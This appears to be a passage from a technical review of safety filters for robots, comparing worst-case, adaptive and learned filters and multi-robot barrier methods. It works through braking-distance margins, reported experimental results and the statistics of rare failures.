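Exploitability is hard to measure because it depends on the best possible opponent. Wu and colleagues instead used the strongest opponent among the nine methods and calculated its net win rate, the share of games it won minus the share it lost. This was 0.11 against filtered training and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the other methods. Some opponents had no filter, so filtered training also held up against players the theorem doesn't cover. But these opponents had not trained specifically to beat it, and one that had might find weaknesses they missed.

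### Trials against a human

Wu and colleagues then put the policies on a physical robot, which played the asymmetric game against a person. They tested each method in ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender.

| Training | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: safe rounds | Defending: line held | Defending: safe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
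| Violation penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Filtered training had the best results in both roles, but its lead over early termination was only one or two rounds out of ten, which could easily be chance. The person also moved faster against the robot trained with the filter, with an average peak speed of 2.14 m/s when the robot attacked, compared with 1.86 m/s against early termination. The CPO defender was safe in all ten rounds but never held the line, because it wandered across the field without challenging the person. The trials did not include policies that used the filter only in deployment, so the evidence for training with the filter comes from simulation.

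### The cost of expecting the worst

Most people and vehicles that a robot meets are not trying to hit it. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters* argues that worst-case assumptions should matter only near unsafe states, since a good filter leaves most actions alone elsewhere. That may hold in open space, but in a crowd or dense traffic a robot is near an unsafe state most of the time. If it assumes the worst there, it may stop altogether, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot that knows everyone's path in advance can freeze if it does not expect people to make room.

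*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measured this drawback in simulated traffic by comparing two safety filters for a robot car. A worst-case reachability filter guarded against anything the other driver could physically do. An adaptive filter estimated whether the driver tended to yield or to lead, and ignored very unlikely manoeuvres. When the driver behaved unexpectedly, the adaptive filter guarded against more manoeuvres, up to the full worst case.

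Neither filter allowed a collision in 20 encounters with each type of driver in each setting. With cooperative drivers at a roundabout, the worst-case filter overrode the car's planner about five times as often as the adaptive filter, which earned 28 per cent more reward. With drivers who behaved more erratically, the adaptive filter earned 18 per cent more. With distracted drivers who ignored the robot, the two filters performed almost identically, because the adaptive one had reverted to the worst case. A version of the adaptive filter that always relied on its model of the driver, without checking whether the model was wrong, collided in 25 per cent of encounters with distracted drivers.

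Designers can also use recorded traffic to estimate how much collision avoidance people usually leave to others. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) learns each driver's share of the responsibility for satisfying a barrier condition from such data, and *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) extends the idea to larger groups. These shares describe normal driving, so a driver who takes no responsibility creates the same problem as the unfiltered robot at 2 m/s.

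Guarding against the worst case does not always make a robot safer, even against a hostile opponent. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) simulated a car that meets a person crossing the road on foot or on a Segway, following a policy trained to cause failures. A learned filter that guarded against every possible movement kept the car safe in 77.7 per cent of 1,000 trials, and the car completed its task in 37.6 per cent. A filter that inferred what kind of road user the car faced, and where that person was going, raised these figures to 94.3 and 99.8 per cent. The first filter may have done worse because guarding against every movement left so few safe states that the car was often outside them, where the filter could not guarantee safety.

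The hostile person learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain. In 475 of a further 20,000 trials, the person did something that the filter had ruled out, and 338 of those trials ended in a collision or with the car off the road. Of the other 19,525 trials, 100 ended the same way.

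## Filters that are learned or rest on uncertain models

A filter can prevent collisions only if its model correctly predicts the effect of each action. Engineers without a reliable model must learn one from data, but the robot has to explore to collect that data, and it needs a correct filter to explore without colliding. Dalal et al. (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that an agent with a random policy and no prior knowledge cannot be guaranteed to stay within its limits early in training. Every way around this problem uses information from another source, such as a rough model, recordings of earlier operation or a simulator.

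A robot can sometimes improve a rough model without going near danger. Suppose engineers know only that its brakes can slow it at between 1 and 3 m/s². A filter that assumes the weakest braking requires 0.72 m of clearance at 1.2 m/s. If the robot tests its brakes far from any wall and measures a deceleration between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s², the filter needs only 0.38 m. This works if the brakes behave the same way near the wall. Tests far from walls would not help the robot learn how it bounces off one.

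### What a guarantee assumes

A filter's guarantee depends on several assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and any of them can fail.

| Assumption about | Example of a failure | Consequence at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Worn brakes slow the robot by 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 | It needs 0.48 m to stop, not 0.36 m |
| Sensing | A range sensor reads 10 cm too long | The robot starts braking 10 cm too late |
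| Delay | The brakes respond 0.1 s later than expected | The robot travels another 12 cm before it slows |
| Other agents | Another robot has no filter | The gap closes faster than the filter allows for |

Even a small error in the delay can cause a crash. If τ is the time between measuring the clearance and the brakes taking effect, a robot with speed v and braking b needs

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

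to stop. With a speed of 1.2 m/s, braking of 2 m/s² and an assumed delay of 0.1 s, this is 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48 m, so the filter brakes 0.48 m from the wall. If the delay is really 0.2 s, the robot covers 0.24 m before it starts to slow and has only 0.24 m left. It hits the wall at

$$\sqrt{1.2^2 - 2 \times 2 \times 0.24} \approx 0.69 \text{ m/s}$$

which is more than half its original speed. The filter's calculation contains no mistake that a check of the software would reveal. Only the delay is wrong.

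### Adding a margin

The simplest remedy is to put a limit on each error and plan for the worst combination. Suppose the robot's speed may be 0.1 m/s higher than measured and its position 5 cm closer to the wall, the delay may be as long as 0.2 s, and the brakes may be as weak as 1.6 m/s². The required clearance is then

$$0.05 + 1.3 \times 0.2 + \frac{1.3^2}{2 \times 1.6} \approx 0.84 \text{ m}$$

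instead of 0.48 m. No collision is needed to build this filter, and none occurs if the limits are right. But the extra 36 cm makes the filter more conservative.

Finding the right limits is harder than using them. If engineers measure an error in 99 test runs under unchanging conditions, there is still a 1 per cent chance that the error in the next run will exceed the largest one measured. A few extreme measurements can also make the margin impractically large, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone filter did not cover the largest errors.

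### Learning the error while the filter runs

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) let the safety margin shrink as data accumulate. They start with a rough model of motion and learn its error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the error in each state and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty is small near states the robot has visited and larger elsewhere.

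A barrier filter runs throughout and uses both quantities. For a robot approaching a wall, its condition amounts to

$$h - v\,\Delta t + \mu - k\sigma \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h$$

where h is the current clearance, μ the estimated error in the predicted clearance, and σ the uncertainty of that estimate. The designer chooses η, the share of the clearance that the robot may use up in one step, and k, which sets the level of caution. With k = 2, the true error lies within the allowed range about 95 per cent of the time.

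Suppose the robot has 0.8 m of clearance, each step lasts 0.1 s and η is 0.1. With a perfect model, the robot could approach at up to 0.8 m/s. If the data suggest that it slides 1 cm further per step than the model predicts, with an uncertainty of 1 cm, the limit falls to 0.5 m/s. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 2 mm, the limit rises to 0.66 m/s.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, the learner had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, although the filter's model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 per cent. In the other, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep at least 2 m from its neighbours, using a model that ignored drag. The filtered learners never left the safe region in either task. Without the filter, almost all the car-following trials had collisions, even late in training.

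The method can work without collisions, but it requires a good deal of prior knowledge. Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer supplies a valid safe set, which is hard to compute. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter permits the smallest violation it can find. In the first episode, the Gaussian process has no measurements, so the filter depends on the uncertainty the designer chose in advance. The Gaussian process needs computation that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and Cheng and colleagues kept only the latest batch of about 1,000.

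### Learning a safety layer from recorded data

Dalal and colleagues do without a model of motion. They learn only how an action changes a safety signal c, such as the robot's position along a corridor, over one time step:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

A small neural network learns the sensitivity g(s) from records of single steps. The safety layer then makes the smallest change to each proposed action that keeps the predicted signal below its limit. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a short formula gives this change when only one limit matters at a time.

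Suppose the robot is at 0.85 m, the layer's limit is 0.90 m, and the layer estimates that each 1 m/s of speed moves the robot 0.10 m per step. A proposed speed of 1.2 m/s would take it to 0.97 m by this estimate, so the layer reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. If each 1 m/s actually moves the robot 0.12 m, it ends at 0.91 m, just past the limit. This overshoot is harmless if the wall is at 1.0 m, which is why Dalal and colleagues set the layer's limits some way inside the real ones.

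Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without crossing a boundary. An episode ended if the ball or spaceship crossed one, so the data collection included violations. They compare this to an industrial plant where a cautious backup controller takes over at a warning threshold. For a robot, the boundary could be a line on the floor half a metre from the wall, and crossing it would trigger an emergency brake.

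After this preparation, the learner committed no violations in any task, across ten random seeds per task. The published counts come from an evaluation episode run after each training episode, but Dalal and colleagues state that learning itself was also free of violations. Penalties near the boundary did not eliminate violations at any of the six distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer found a good policy, because the other learners kept crossing a boundary, which ended their episodes before they reached the target.

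When Dalal and colleagues collected training data by holding one random action for a whole episode, the network predicted the safety signal better, but the safety layer worked less well. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a learned filter is safe.

The method also looks only one step ahead, so the margin has to cover the robot's stopping distance. A margin of 0.05 was enough for a slow spaceship between walls 1 unit apart. A robot that drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² would need a margin of 1 m.

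### Moving the collisions into simulation

Engineers can also train the whole filter in a simulator, where it can learn from as many crashes as it needs, but the filter then inherits the simulator's errors. If the simulated brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s² and the real ones by only 1.5 m/s², the filter will brake 12 cm too late at 1.2 m/s. Varying the simulated braking between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s² would teach the filter to allow for weaker brakes, but would also make it more cautious.

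| Approach | What engineers need first | Where collisions or violations happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | A rough model and correct limits on its errors | Nowhere, if the limits hold |
| Gaussian process with a barrier filter | A rough model and a valid safe set | Nowhere, with high probability |
| One-step safety layer | Records of varied actions | In the recorded data, at a limit that can be set well short of contact |
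| Filter trained in simulation | A realistic simulator | In the simulator, and on the robot where the simulator is wrong |

### Learned barriers for large teams

For large teams, hand-made barriers tend to be either too cautious or impossible to satisfy within the robots' limits, so researchers have trained neural networks to replace them. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) represents a team as a graph in which each robot is a node linked to the robots and obstacles within its sensing range. A graph neural network combines the information from these links into a barrier value for each robot, however many neighbours it has.

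The network gives each neighbour a weight that falls to zero at the edge of the sensing range, so the barrier value does not jump when a neighbour comes into range. If such a barrier satisfies its condition for every robot, it provably keeps a team of any size safe. Only a limited number of robots can fit around any one robot without colliding, so adding robots elsewhere creates no new kind of encounter.

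Training uses simulated collisions. The algorithm labels a state unsafe if it contains a collision, and safe if the current policy would avoid collisions for a fixed number of steps, 32 in most tasks. It leaves other states unlabelled because a collision may already be unavoidable in them. The barrier network learns to give safe states positive values and unsafe states negative ones. A central optimiser then finds the joint action that satisfies the barrier condition while staying as close as possible to the action of a simple goal-seeking controller. Each robot's policy learns to imitate its part of this joint action. After training, no filter checks the policy's actions.

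Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with 8 robots. In tests with more than 1,000, over 80 per cent of the robots never collided during a run. At exactly 80 per cent, about 200 of 1,024 robots would collide. In less crowded tests with 128 obstacles, more than 98 per cent of robots reached their goals safely. On hardware, six small Crazyflie drones swapped positions in 32 trials without a collision. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot formally verify the trained network. The barrier condition also holds only if every robot follows the same policy.

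*GCBF+* requires a known model of motion and a controller that already knows how to reach the goal. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, remove both requirements with a method called DGPPO. Its barrier is the worst safety value that the current policy would reach from a given state:

$$V(x) = \max_{k \ge 0} c(x_k)$$

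where c is negative when the robots are apart and positive when they overlap. A value of −0.10 m means that the robots would come no closer than 10 cm. The barrier condition then allows the next value to rise no higher than −0.07 m. This resembles the braking prediction for connected cars, with the current policy in place of full braking. The algorithm can estimate V from simulated runs without knowing the equations of motion.

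DGPPO has no filter during training. The learner uses the result of an action to improve task performance if the action satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise only to reduce the violation. In one task, replacing the learned barrier with the plain distance between objects lowered the safety rate by about 15 per cent.

A DGPPO policy trained with 8 agents had a safety rate of 100 per cent with 8 agents, 98.7 per cent with 32 and 98.5 per cent with 512. With 512 agents, about eight violated their limits in an average run. The agents were spaced as widely in these tests as in training, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the policy does not generalise to much denser crowds.

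Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, address a different weakness of *GCBF+*, which is that robots can get stuck behind obstacles because the simple controller keeps steering them straight towards the goal. Their method, HJB-GNN, learns a value function V for the future cost of reaching the goal. It trains V to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which says that along the best path, the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the robot incurs it. The action that the policy learns to imitate is

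$$u = -\tfrac{1}{2} R^{-1} g^{\top}\big(\nabla V - \lambda \nabla h\big)$$

where R sets the cost of effort, g describes how actions affect motion, and h is a learned graph barrier. The term with V drives the robot towards its goal, and the term with h pushes it away from danger. The multiplier λ is zero if the goal-seeking action already satisfies the barrier condition. Otherwise it is just large enough to satisfy it.

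HJB-GNN also trained with 8 robots and 8 obstacles. In tests with 256 and 1,024 robots, it had higher safety rates than *GCBF+*, and its advantage grew with the number of obstacles. Up to eight real Crazyflie drones swapped positions in four arrangements without colliding. The proof assumes an exact value function and a valid barrier, but the trained networks only approximate them.

| Method | Robots in training | Robots in tests | Safety rate after training | Safe during training? |
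|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ | 8 | Up to 1,024 | Over 80% with more than 1,000 robots | No, collisions provide the labels |
| DGPPO | 8 | Up to 512 | 98.5% with 512 | No, agents explore without a filter |
| HJB-GNN | 8 | Up to 1,024 | Higher than GCBF+ in the same tests | No, collisions provide the labels |

The three safety rates cannot be compared directly because the tests differed in crowding and in how the robots moved. All three methods produce policies that collide less often after training. A team that has to learn on real hardware would still need a separate filter.

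### Certain, probable and measured safety

Calling a system safe can mean very different things. In the strictest sense, which Oh and colleagues define, the probability of failure is exactly zero under stated conditions. A shield with a correct model meets this standard. Methods that learn a model usually offer safety only with high probability. Examples are Cheng and colleagues' filter and Safaoui and colleagues' drone filter, which keeps the estimated risk below a set limit. For policies such as *GCBF+*, the only evidence of safety is measured results. The same is true of Oh and colleagues' learned value-based filter, which let some violations through.

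High probability at each step can amount to low probability over a whole training run. If each step has an independent probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-pn}$$

| Failure rate per step | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
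| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A robot that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours, and ten robots together take that many in under three hours. Over thousands of steps, some errors will almost certainly fall outside the 95 per cent range in the Gaussian process example, though such an error does not necessarily cause a collision.

It takes many tests to show that failures are rare. The 32 drone flights without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 9 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that a robot fails no more than once in 100 million steps, engineers would need about 300 million steps without a failure, which would take nearly a year of continuous operation at ten steps a second.

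In practice, filter failures are rarely independent. A filter that misjudges one corner of a room may work until the robot goes there and then fail on every visit. Learning makes such visits more likely if the mistake lets the robot earn more reward, as it did with the ineffective barrier filter in the *FAITH* experiments. A failure rate measured with an early policy can therefore greatly underestimate the rate with a later one.
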